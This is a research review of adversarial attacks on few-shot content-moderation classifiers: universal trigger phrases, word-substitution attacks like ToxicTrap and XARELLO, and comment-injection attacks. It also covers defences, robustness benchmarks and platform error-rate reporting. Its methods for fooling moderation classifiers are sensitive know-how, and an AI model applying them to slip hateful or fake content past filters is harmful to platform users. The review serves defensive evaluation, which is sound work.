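Arockiaraj and colleagues had 8,544 training sentences, whereas a team with 16 examples per class has only 32 posts for a two-class task. The team can make 3,200 training texts by adding 100 different phrases to each post, but these texts still contain only 32 different messages. The classifier could learn to recognise those 32 posts with any phrase added, without learning to ignore phrases in new posts.

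Searching for the phrases also takes time. Xu and Wang's search took half an hour to find a three-token phrase on RoBERTa-large, so 100 rounds at that speed would take about two days.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CR-UTP*, report a rare test of adversarial training in this setting. They used RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class to classify short reviews of films, and attacked it with a universal trigger. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate only from 91.9% to 80.7%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by nearly seven points. It gave almost no protection against an attack that replaces words, which still succeeded 91.1% of the time.

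A team with few labelled posts could instead train the public model to resist triggers before fine-tuning it. The team could insert trigger phrases into Wikipedia passages with masked words and train the model to predict those words despite the triggers, which would require no labels. However, the later fine-tuning might undo some of the protection, and an attacker could search the new model for triggers if the team published it.

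### Voting over masked copies

Lou and colleagues designed a defence for few-shot, prompt-based classifiers. It makes many copies of a post, masks a random 70% of the words in each, classifies every copy and chooses the most common label. If most copies no longer contain the trigger, the trigger should not change the result.

For a trigger of $r$ words, the chance that a copy hides all of them is about $p^r$, where $p$ is the share of words masked. Lou and colleagues assume that even one visible trigger word is enough to fool the classifier, so they require

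$$p^r > 0.5$$

The table shows what this means for a short post and a news article.

| Words in trigger | Share of words to mask | Words left of a 20-word post | Words left of a 500-word article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 250 |
| 2 | 71% | 6 | 146 |
| 3 | 79% | 4 | 103 |
| 5 | 87% | 3 | 65 |

A classifier may still recognise satire from 103 scattered words, but four words of a tweet often give no indication of whether it is hateful. When Lou and colleagues tested an ordinary template on short film reviews, accuracy fell from 91% with a tenth of the words masked to 52% with nine tenths masked, hardly better than guessing. They chose to mask 70%, which falls just short of their own condition for a two-word trigger, so any success against longer triggers depends on those triggers losing some of their strength when broken up.

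Lou and colleagues search for better templates to keep the classifier useful with so little text. A small language model proposes extra template words and gets a reward when the classifier labels masked examples correctly. It gets a second reward when the classifier's predictions on masked text match those of the original template on the full text. This lets the team use what the classifier has already learned, which helps when labelled examples are scarce. The five best templates then vote on each post.

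The table gives results against TrojLLM, an attack that searches for a universal trigger by trial and error.

| Task | Ordinary accuracy, undefended | Ordinary accuracy, defended | Accuracy under attack, undefended | Accuracy under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 92.7% | 85.7% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 95.4% | 85.6% | 51.4% | 82.9% |

The defence worked better on the longer Yelp reviews. On film reviews, the trigger still succeeded 50.6% of the time, down from 91.9%. Masking with an ordinary template only reduced the trigger's success rate on film reviews to 85.3%, so most of the improvement came from searching for better templates.

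Lou and colleagues also report that the defence cut the attack success rate on news topics from 94.5% to 18.8%, but that accuracy under attack was about 79% both with and without it. A trigger that fooled the undefended classifier 94.5% of the time could not have left it 79% accurate, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

They do not describe an attacker who searched for triggers against the masked classifier itself. They also did not test on hate speech, fake news or fake reviews of the kind in the moderation datasets. The Yelp task was only to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

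### Guarantees for inserted phrases

Classifying altered copies of a post and taking a vote on the label can sometimes prove that no short trigger will change the result. Such a proof, called a certificate, covers every phrase up to a certain length, including phrases an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. Certificates usually allow a small chance of error because the defender can test only a sample of the possible copies.

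Inserting a phrase makes the post longer, which certificates designed only for word substitutions do not cover. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes random parts of the input instead of masking them, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extends this method to text classifiers with several classes. The certificates measure an attack by its edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. *AdaptDel* (2025) writes the guarantee for a classifier $f$ and a post $x$ as

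$$f(\bar{x}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \bar{x} \text{ within } r \text{ edits of } x$$

A three-token trigger is three insertions, so a certificate with $r = 3$ rules it out wherever the attacker puts it.

The proof is short when the attacker only inserts words. Suppose the defence deletes each token with probability $p$, and the classifier answers "hate" on a share $\mu$ of the shortened copies of a hateful post. After the attacker adds $r$ tokens, a copy loses all of them with probability $p^r$. What remains is then exactly the kind of copy that the original post would have produced, and the classifier answers "hate" on a share $\mu$ of those. Even if every other copy fools the classifier, "hate" wins a two-class vote as long as

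$$p^r \mu > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With a deletion rate of $p = 0.9$ and a three-token trigger, $p^r$ is 0.729, so "hate" needs at least 69% of the votes on the unaltered post. With $p = 0.8$, it needs 98%. Deleting more text makes the condition easier to meet but leaves less text to classify. If a 20-word tweet is hateful because of a single insult, that word survives in only 10% of copies at $p = 0.9$ and 20% at $p = 0.8$. "Hate" could then get enough votes only if the classifier also gave that label to most of the copies without the insult.

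Random deletion is better suited to long inputs, and RS-Del was tested on malware detection in software files. Four of the six attacks in those tests made far more edits than the certificate covered. The defended detector still had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six, so random deletion can help beyond what it guarantees. AdaptDel makes the deletion rate adjustable, but tweets remain a problem because, even with a unanimous vote, the condition above requires deleting more than 79% of the tokens to guarantee protection against a three-token phrase.

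Computing time is another obstacle. Lou and colleagues needed about eight seconds to certify one sentence with their masking method on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, a million posts would take about 93 days. Labelling without a certificate takes less computation, since they used 100 votes for ordinary masked classification and 1,000 predictions for a certificate, but it still takes far more than running the classifier once.

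## Robustness benchmarks for misinformation and hate-speech classifiers

Most robustness tests on misinformation and hate speech use classifiers trained on thousands of labelled posts. The simulated attacker edits each post separately, trying one version after another until the label changes. A spammer can instead reuse one phrase, such as "Videos Loading Replay", across many posts, so the results of these tests can't be used to predict how often such a phrase would fool a few-shot classifier. But the tests measure some things the trigger studies left out, such as how many attempts an attacker needs and which way the labels change.

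### Four misinformation tasks and one score

The broadest of these benchmarks is BODEGA, which Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) introduced in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*. It has four tasks:

| Task | What the classifier reads | What counts as non-credible | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole article | The source is strongly partisan | 60,235 |
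| Propaganda | One sentence | It uses a propaganda technique | 12,675 |
| Fact-checking | A claim and passages from Wikipedia | The passages refute the claim | 172,763 |
| Rumours | A tweet and the replies to it | The thread starts with a rumour | 8,694 |

For each task, Przybyła and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, BERT, and two versions of Google's generative model Gemma, with two and seven billion weights. The smallest training set is 68 times the size of the 128 posts that Xu and colleagues used for fake news. Przybyła and colleagues then ran eight existing attacks, most of which replace words with near-synonyms, on about 400 texts per task. The attacker can make unlimited attempts and sees the classifier's probability for each one.

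For each text, BODEGA multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{score} = \text{label change} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}$$

The first is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. The second comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The third is

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of single-character edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

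In one published example, the recurrent network had correctly labelled a sentence about the Trump administration and Russia as propaganda with 95% confidence. The attacker tested 26 versions before finding that replacing the first word, "Despite", with "Given" changed the label. The replacement takes six edits in a 131-character sentence, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/131 ≈ 0.95. The study does not give the sentence's semantic similarity, but this attack's average on propaganda is 0.69. With that value, the score is 1 × 0.69 × 0.95 ≈ 0.66.

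An attack's overall score is its average over all texts, with failures counted as zero. An attack that succeeds on half of the texts with a score of 0.66 each averages 0.33, and so does one that succeeds on a third of them with almost invisible edits. A moderation team would want to know which of these attacks it faces, so the success rate and the similarity scores, which Przybyła and colleagues also report, are more useful than the combined score.

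The character score is also a poor measure of how much an inserted phrase stands out. Adding "Videos Loading Replay" and a space to the 131-character sentence takes 22 edits and gives a character similarity of 0.86. The same insertion in a 4,000-character news article would give a similarity above 0.99, although a reader would notice the phrase at the top just as easily.

With unlimited attempts, the attacks usually worked. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words with alternatives that BERT suggests, changed 90% of labels on hyperpartisan news, 83% on fact-checking and 62% on rumours, averaged over the four classifiers. On propaganda, a method that repeatedly combines the most promising altered texts changed 84%. Rumour threads may be harder to attack because they contain many posts, each with some clue to credibility, so the attacker has to alter more of the text.

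### Larger language models against smaller classifiers

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that modern large language models are often more vulnerable than smaller ones, with attacks on Gemma up to 27% more successful than those on BERT. The table shows the best score any attack achieved. "One-way" tests include only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly flagged, while "two-way" tests include all texts and count any change of label.

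| Task and test | Recurrent network | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news, one-way | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Hyperpartisan news, two-way | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Propaganda, one-way | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Propaganda, two-way | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Fact-checking, one-way | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Fact-checking, two-way | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
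| Rumours, one-way | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Rumours, two-way | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The 27% is the relative difference between 0.41 and 0.52 in the one-way fact-checking test. The larger Gemma model was also slightly more vulnerable than BERT in the one-way tests on propaganda and rumours, but much less vulnerable on hyperpartisan news. In the two-way tests, it did better than BERT on two tasks, worse on one and about the same on the other. A larger model is therefore not reliably safer, although these results don't show that it is usually more vulnerable.

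BERT and Gemma differed in fine-tuning method as well as size. Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT's weights but used low-rank adaptation at reduced numerical precision for Gemma. The largest model they compared had seven billion weights, so the results don't show how today's much larger models would perform.

### Attacks with limited attempts

BERT-ATTACK needed an average of 648 attempts per article to attack BERT on hyperpartisan news. A platform would probably block an account that submitted hundreds of versions of the same article. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) limit the attacker to 50 attempts per text, estimating that social media sites allow between 10 and 100 posts a day.

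The paper's own attack uses a language model to rephrase each part of the text, for example in a more informal style. A program splits the result into separate changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in", and tests them alone and in combination. A simpler version submits the rephrased text without splitting it. The table shows the share of BERT classifiers' labels that each method changed within 50 attempts.

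| Task | BERT-ATTACK | Rephrasing, separate changes | Rephrasing, unsplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article when its number of attempts was limited. It first removes each word in turn to find out which ones matter, and the articles average 709 words, so it ran out of attempts before replacing anything. With no limit, it had changed 96.5% of labels on the same task.

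The unsplit rephrasings changed the most labels but were less similar in meaning to the original. On propaganda, their average semantic similarity was 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the separate changes. Two linguists compared successful rephrasing attacks with successful older attacks on the same texts. When they had a preference, they judged rephrasing better at preserving meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. They found it only slightly more natural on propaganda and rumours, and less natural on fact-checking, where they preferred the older attacks about 60% of the time.

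An attacker who targets the same platform for months could also learn from earlier attempts. In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) present XARELLO, which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to learn which word replacements a particular classifier is vulnerable to. The table gives results for fact-checking with a BERT classifier.

| Attack | Labels changed | Average attempts per text |
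|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 77.0% | 146.7 |
| XARELLO before learning | 86.2% | 74.1 |
| XARELLO after learning | 99.5% | 7.4 |

The 7.4 attempts don't include the learning phase, in which XARELLO went through 3,200 practice texts 20 times. It made 5 to 25 attempts on each text every time, or between 320,000 and 1.6 million in total. After learning, it needs about 139 fewer attempts per text than BERT-ATTACK, so an attacker would have to attack at least 2,300 texts to make up for the practice attempts. If the platform retrained its classifier in the meantime, some of that practice would be wasted. Learning also helped less with long texts. On hyperpartisan news, XARELLO changed only 58.3% of BERT's labels, far fewer than BERT-ATTACK did with unlimited attempts.

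XARELLO resembles a universal trigger more than the other attacks do, because it looks for weaknesses that many texts share. But it must query the classifier to find them, whereas the search that produced "Videos Loading Replay" needs no queries. Every attack in these three studies except a blind paraphraser also relies on the classifier's probabilities. A user normally learns only whether a post stayed up, so real attackers would probably need more attempts than the tables suggest.

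### Toxic comments

In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) tested only attacks that make a classifier label toxic comments as harmless, which is the direction that helps an abuser. Their attack, ToxicTrap, ranks the words in a comment by how much each one affects the classifier's answer. It then changes the words, starting with the most important, by misspelling them, swapping in look-alike characters or substituting words with similar meanings.

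| Classifier | Training texts | Attack success rate | Average attempts | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic or harmless | 1.48 million | 99.3% | 48 | 6.8% |
| Several toxicity labels at once | 1.48 million | 98.8% | 49 | 7.0% |
| Hateful, offensive or harmless tweets | 20,000 | 72.2% | 48 | 19.4% |

The classifier in the middle row is multi-label, so it can mark one comment as, for example, both an insult and a threat. An attack succeeds only if the classifier drops every toxic label and calls the comment harmless. This stricter condition gave almost no protection, and neither did training on 1.48 million comments. A team with a few-shot classifier therefore can't rely on more labelled posts alone to protect it against misspellings and word swaps, even though extra examples weakened the adversarial triggers of Xu and colleagues.

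Adversarial training worked much better. Bespalov and colleagues added attacked tweets to the training data, retrained the tweet classifier and attacked it again.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Recall on ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 72.2% | 71.0% |
| With ToxicTrap examples | 11.2% | 72.3% |
| With examples from five other attacks | 6.1% | 64.1% |

Recall is the share of each class that the classifier finds, averaged here over the three classes. The classifier in the bottom row has the lowest attack success rate, but it also misses more tweets when it isn't under attack. If recall for toxic tweets equalled the average, it would catch about 64.1% × 93.9% ≈ 60% of them under attack, compared with 64% for the classifier trained on ToxicTrap examples and 20% for the original. The classifier with the lowest attack success rate would then miss slightly more toxic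 tweets than the one trained on ToxicTrap examples.

These gains came from a training set of 20,000 tweets. Adversarial training gave much less protection in the few-shot experiment by Lou and colleagues.

### HateCheck's functional tests

A classifier can also fail on unaltered posts. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote short test cases for 29 functions that a hate-speech detector should perform, drawing on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. Each function has its own labelled cases, so a developer can see which kinds of post a detector misclassifies, not just its overall accuracy. The tests revealed serious weaknesses in two popular commercial detectors and in models close to the best of the time.

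Many of the tests contrast hateful and harmless posts that share words. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women", which a detector should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it should not. Other cases quote hateful language to condemn it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages, with 27 functions in nine of them and 25 in Mandarin.

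A few-shot team can use HateCheck without labelling more posts. The team could also test a trigger phrase by adding it to every test case. If "Videos Loading Replay" made a classifier pass "I hate women" and flag "I hate pizza", the phrase would be causing errors in both directions rather than specifically disguising hate. Results for each functional test could show that a phrase hides, say, insults containing slurs but not threats.

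### Comments that change an article's label

Some fake news detectors also read the comments below an article, so people other than its author can influence how it is classified. *MALCOM* (2020) describes an attack that generates such comments and leaves the article unchanged. Across five detectors, the attack succeeded on average about 94% of the time when the attacker wanted articles labeled "real" and 93.5% of the time when the attacker wanted them labeled "fake". When the attacker had no access to the detector's internals, the attack still produced the label "real" 90% of the time.

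Someone who wants a platform to suppress a rival's accurate article could try to make the classifier label it fake, though this would be useless to a spammer. The classifiers of Xu and colleagues take only the post as input, so a trigger phrase in the comments would not affect them. A platform that adds comments to the classifier's input would have to test trigger phrases placed there too.

Filtering out strange or machine-written comments may not be enough to protect a classifier. In the survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (July 2026), Wei, Hu and colleagues describe an attack that selects comments written by real users and inserts them below an article. They found no published defence aimed at it. They also list an attack in which short, reusable phrases distort the judgments of language models that assess text without fine-tuning. Replacing a few-shot classifier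 with a prompted model therefore does not rule out attacks with trigger phrases.

### Single words and prepared texts

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) measure how often one word can change a classifier's answer. For each word $w$ in the vocabulary, they define $\kappa(w)$ as the share of correctly classified sentences whose label changes when $w$ replaces one of the sentence's words, at whichever position works. The classifier's robustness is then

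$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

where $|V|$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. If a vocabulary had only four words, with values of 5%, 10%, 25% and 40%, the average would be 20% and the robustness 80%.

Testing every word in every position would take too long. For 128 posts of 30 words and a vocabulary of 30,000, it would require about 115 million classifications. The search instead uses the gradient to rank replacements and stops after a run of failures. This can miss successful replacements, so the classifier may be less robust than reported.

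The study that introduced SP-Attack found that 95% of words could each change the classification of at least 6.5% of sentences, counting replacements that alter the meaning or spoil the grammar. SP-Attack adds checks for fluency and similarity and uses only the 50 most effective words. It succeeded on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of film reviews by changing a single word in each. Finding those 50 words requires access to the classifier's inner workings, but an insider could leak the list to others. In film reviews, changing one word can also reverse the opinion, and an automatic similarity score may not detect this.

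An outside attacker can instead use other models to prepare several versions of a text. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four substitute classifiers to help choose synonyms and select ten versions of each text. The attack succeeds if any version fools the target. Against BERT, it succeeded on 58.8% of news items and 99.1% of long film reviews. It also fooled a Google sentiment service on 75.3% of 100 Yelp reviews and an Alibaba service on 64.1%.

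Allowing ten attempts inflates these rates, as the best-of-three rule does in the trigger studies. An average version might have changed as few as 5.9% of the labels on news items. The attack also covered only sentiment and news topics, so its near-perfect result on film reviews is weak evidence about hate speech or fake news.

Unlike the trigger search by Xu and colleagues, SEP-Attack has to prepare new versions of every text and needs classifiers that already perform the same task.

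### Designing a test for a few-shot classifier

The result from testing a single few-shot classifier may depend on its template. On fake reviews, the trigger phrases of Xu and colleagues looked fairly harmless with hand-written templates but changed 70.1% of correct answers with null templates. The choice of training posts can matter too, since Nookala and colleagues' results with 16 examples per class varied from run to run. Combining five training samples with four templates would give 20 classifiers to test. Adding more test posts instead would make the result for one classifier more precise, but wouldn't show how much results vary between classifiers.

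The test should also include random phrases as a control. On hate speech, random words succeeded more than half as often as the searched five-token phrases, so much of the effect may come from disturbing the text in any way. The random phrases need the same length, position and number of attempts as the searched ones. If the tester picks the best of 100 searched phrases, the control should be the best of 100 random phrases, chosen on the same posts. The tester should then try both on new posts, so that a phrase that did well by chance isn't mistaken for a strong attack.

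For each trigger phrase, a team should report separately how many harmful posts it hides and how many harmless posts it causes to be flagged. In BODEGA's rumour task, the best attack on BERT scored 0.20 when any change of label counted, but 0.39 when the attacker had to disguise a rumour that BERT had caught. Someone who saw only the first figure would underestimate the danger by about half. On fact-checking, the score was higher when any change counted, at 0.53 compared with 0.41. Wrongly flagged posts matter to users even if no attacker intends them, and an attack like Malcom's might aim to cause them.

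Human raters have to check that the original labels still apply to the altered texts. Przybyła and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring attacks against the recurrent network on each of BODEGA's four tasks, and found that 14 of the 80 had changed the meaning so much that the label might no longer hold. Eight of the 14 were rumours. In one fact-checking example, the attack changed the year of a film from 1986 to 1987. This edit scores well because it changes only one character, but it makes a true claim false, so the classifier's new answer is correct. Some of ToxicTrap's word swaps have a similar problem. One replaced a homophobic slur with "wolf", and the resulting tweet may no longer be abusive. Raters need to see only the texts for which the classifier's answer changed, so a small team can do the work.

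A robustness test must let the attacker change methods. The hyperpartisan news classifier looked invulnerable when tested with only BERT-ATTACK and 50 attempts, but rephrasing changed 30% of its labels within the same limit. Testers of a few-shot classifier should therefore repeat the search for trigger phrases with any new defence switched on. A separate test should give an outside attacker few attempts and no access to probabilities. Wei, Hu and colleagues call for more tests under such limits, because many published attacks assume more access than real attackers have.

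Benchmarks should also report accuracy on ordinary posts with every result. Wei, Hu and colleagues warn that a defence can look effective just because it rejects many inputs. For example, a hate-speech filter that flagged every post would reduce any trigger's success rate to zero.

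## Evidence from deployed content moderation

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has moderated live posts with Few-Shot Learner, a system it announced in December 2021. The system can learn a new rule from fewer than 50 labelled examples. It differs considerably from the classifiers that "Videos Loading Replay" fooled, because its base model was private and Meta had already trained it on years of labelled posts.

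### Meta's Few-Shot Learner

In *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* (2021), Meta says it usually needs several months to collect and label the thousands or millions of examples for a new classifier. Its Few-Shot Learner was meant to cut this to weeks. Developers can give the model only a written policy, give it the policy and fewer than 50 examples, or fine-tune it on a small labelled set. One early task was to find posts that come close to inciting violence, such as "Does that guy need all of his teeth?"

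Meta's Few-Shot Learner uses few examples only in the last stage of its training. According to *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021), the model first learns from billions of pieces of general text, then from rule-breaking and borderline posts that Meta has labelled over the years, and finally from short explanations of a new policy. Xu and colleagues skipped the middle stage when training their classifiers. Few-Shot Learner also processes a post's images and links, so a trigger phrase would have to outweigh those as well.

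To classify a post, Meta's system pairs it with a second sentence, such as "This is hate speech", and judges whether that sentence follows from the post. Wallace and colleagues fooled models on a task of this form by adding single-word triggers to the second sentence only. On Facebook, Meta writes the second sentence and a spammer controls only the post, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

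Meta reports that Few-Shot Learner helped reduce the share of views that went to harmful posts. For hate speech, Meta credits the system jointly with its existing classifiers and, in its newsroom announcement, also with changes to the News Feed, so Few-Shot Learner's own contribution is unknown.

Its current status is also unclear. Meta's two March 2026 announcements about newer moderation systems don't mention it. The company may have retired it or built it into something else.

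### Classifiers that read a written policy

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two classifiers from OpenAI that anyone can download, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A developer supplies a written policy, and the model reasons about each post before deciding whether it breaks the policy. The developer can change a rule by editing the policy instead of labelling new posts.

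Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* names the chat platform Discord among the organisations that helped develop the models, but that doesn't mean Discord uses them for moderation. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets still do better on complex tasks. The new models are best suited to emerging risks, where few labels exist. OpenAI also cautions that it tested the models in 14 languages in a chat setting, and that these tests don't directly measure classification under a policy.

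Because the weights are public, an attacker could search these models for triggers, as Xu and colleagues did with RoBERTa. The policy takes the place of the template. The attacker may not see its exact wording, but could write a similar policy from a platform's published rules. The search would probably be harder than on RoBERTa, because the phrase has to influence a whole passage of reasoning and the final verdict, rather than one masked word. A developer could test whether triggers transfer between policies by searching for phrases under one policy and trying them under several others.

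### Language models at Meta and TikTok

Meta (2026) plans to introduce "more advanced AI systems" over several years, each only after it has consistently outperformed the company's current methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the tools Meta was testing are built on large language models. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta itself credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

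News reports suggest a much wider change. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models took over about half of human review requests in 2025. Meta reportedly wanted to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Axios, also puts AI's share of content review at 50%. But its headline refers to 90% of staff, which is a different claim from 90% of requests.

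The Financial Times also reports that Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If so, they probably learn from far more than a few dozen examples, so they would not be few-shot classifiers in Xu and colleagues' sense.

TikTok stated in its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) that it was piloting language models in moderation. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok's EU disclosure for the first half of 2026 lists about 104 million removed uploads, 94.1% of them removed automatically and without human review. The 94.1% covers every kind of automation, so it doesn't measure how much of the work language models do.

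None of these statements describes a classifier built from a downloadable model and 16 or 64 examples per class. Smaller sites have good reasons to build one, since it is cheap and quick, but this is inferred from the economics.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish figures on their moderation, which the European Commission says include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common reporting templates, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025.

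Meta's main indicator is the automation overturn rate, the percentage of automatically actioned content that it later restores. The *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives a rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. For unpaid content on Facebook, the rate ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian.

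All of these language figures are higher than the combined rate, possibly because it includes kinds of enforcement that Meta seldom reverses, such as account closures. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the period and restored about 0.9 million after complaints. Whatever the reason, the 4.1% figure is a poor guide to an Italian user's risk of wrongful removal.

The same report breaks down complaints by type of violation. A demotion means that Facebook shows a post to fewer people without removing it.

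| Facebook's action | Number of actions | Automated | Complaints | Reversed after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct, removed | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 22,804 |
| Hateful conduct, demoted | 48,115 | 99.9% | 9,516 | 4,358 |
| Fact-checked misinformation, demoted | 8,982,386 | 78% | 207,579 | 9,303 |
| Spam, removed | 10,943,611 | 99% | 389,031 | 105,829 |

For hateful conduct, roughly 12% of complaints about removals and 46% of complaints about demotions succeeded. These shares are approximate because some complaints concern earlier periods. Facebook also demotes posts that it has not judged to break its rules, so the higher share for demotions doesn't necessarily mean that automation makes worse decisions than people.

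The share was about 4% for misinformation. The category's name suggests that fact-checkers had already assessed the claims. If so, much of the automation may consist of finding more copies of them, which is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar article is fake. Meta's table of removals has no row for fake reviews.

Meta also publishes *Precision* (2025), the share of posts it acted on that really broke the rules. It estimates this share by having reviewers relabel a sample of those posts. Precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake.

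Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much smaller figure, putting wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter of 2025. The two figures are compatible. If a platform removes 100 of every 10,000 posts with 91% precision, nine of those removals are wrong. That is only 0.09% of all posts but 9% of removals, and the share of removals matters more to people whose posts are removed.

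TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items. This figure supports ranking TikTok above Meta only if both companies count errors in the same way.

The common templates have not settled such questions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to use them, from eight large platforms, and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness in all eight platforms' data. It also cites earlier work which found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but did not record the matching actions as fully automated in the EU's public database.

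### Harm that the error rates leave out

The overturn rate and precision are both calculated only from posts that the platform acted on. A successful trigger keeps a post out of that group, so neither metric measures performance under deliberate attack. If a platform removes 1,000 posts and restores 40, its overturn rate is 4%. If spammers then publish 500 fake reviews with a trigger and all of them stay up, the rate is still 4%.

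Meta also monitors the number of automated actions and appeals, and how often appeals succeed. A sudden fall in removals might reveal a large attack. A small attack could pass unnoticed, because a spammer whose review stays online has no reason to appeal.

Prevalence is a better measure of missed harm. Meta defines it as the percentage of views that go to rule-breaking content, so it can include posts that the classifiers missed. But Meta has begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If the model that labels the sampled posts shares a weakness with the model that moderates them, the same trigger phrase could fool both without raising the published figure. Having people label part of the sample would guard against this.

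In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 1.94 million complaints from people who disagreed with its decision to leave reported content up. It removed content after about 190,000 of these complaints, or roughly one in ten. Those posts had stayed up after both the original moderation and a user's report, but nobody knows how many of their authors were trying to deceive a classifier.

People in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about content that platforms left up as well as content they removed. Davies (2026) reports that the centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and that its findings indicate that platforms systematically fail to enforce their own hate-speech rules. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so these cases can't be used to calculate an error rate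 for all posts.

Social Media Today reports that 96.3% of the content TikTok removed for breaking its rules came down before any user reported it. That percentage covers only removed content, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech TikTok missed.

### Coded spelling and inserted phrases

Platforms already deal with people who disguise their wording. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) mentions changing code words, slang, emoji meanings and coded language for drug sales. Le collected altered spellings, such as "demokRATs", from real users' online comments.

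Coded spelling is easier to invent than a trigger phrase because it doesn't require a search algorithm. The writer changes the word that is likely to get the post removed and relies on readers to recognise it. The new spelling can also strengthen the message, as "demokRATs" does by adding an insult. A trigger phrase like "Videos Loading Replay" leaves the offending words visible, but the spammer doesn't have to work out which words to disguise.

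Both Xu and colleagues and Xu and Wang ran laboratory experiments, and neither documented a spammer using a universal trigger on a live platform. Outsiders would find such a case hard to confirm. A fake review with a strange phrase might have stayed up because of the phrase, or because the classifier would have missed it anyway. To tell the difference, they would need to run the platform's classifier on the review with and without the phrase.

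Platforms can run that test on their own records by finding unrelated posts that share an unusual word sequence, deleting the sequence and classifying the posts again. If many labels changed from harmless to harmful, the sequence would be worth investigating, even if spammers had found it by luck.

### Obstacles on a live platform

Even if an attacker guesses the base model correctly, the platform may have since replaced it. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. After such a change, a trigger phrase found on the old model would work only if it transferred to the new one.

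Platforms can also examine more than text. Meta describes a system that recognised an account takeover by a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A trigger phrase in a post does not hide these signals. Suppose account checks stop 80% of a spammer's posts, and a trigger phrase gets 36% of the rest past a text classifier that would otherwise have caught them. If the two checks fail independently, about 7% of the posts get through.

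Facebook also automatically limits how fast an account can post and detects identical or nearly identical copies of known violations. Rate limits seriously hinder attacks that need hundreds of attempts, but are less effective against a phrase prepared offline. Copy detection would stop a spammer from reposting a fake review that Facebook had already identified. It would help less against a hundred different reviews that share only three words, unless Facebook searched for those words.

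Human review can depend partly on the classifier. Facebook's software helps choose which posts reviewers see, partly by estimating how likely each post is to break the rules. A trigger phrase that makes a hateful post look harmless to the classifier could therefore also keep reviewers from seeing it. User reports and Meta's audits of randomly sampled decisions could still catch such posts.

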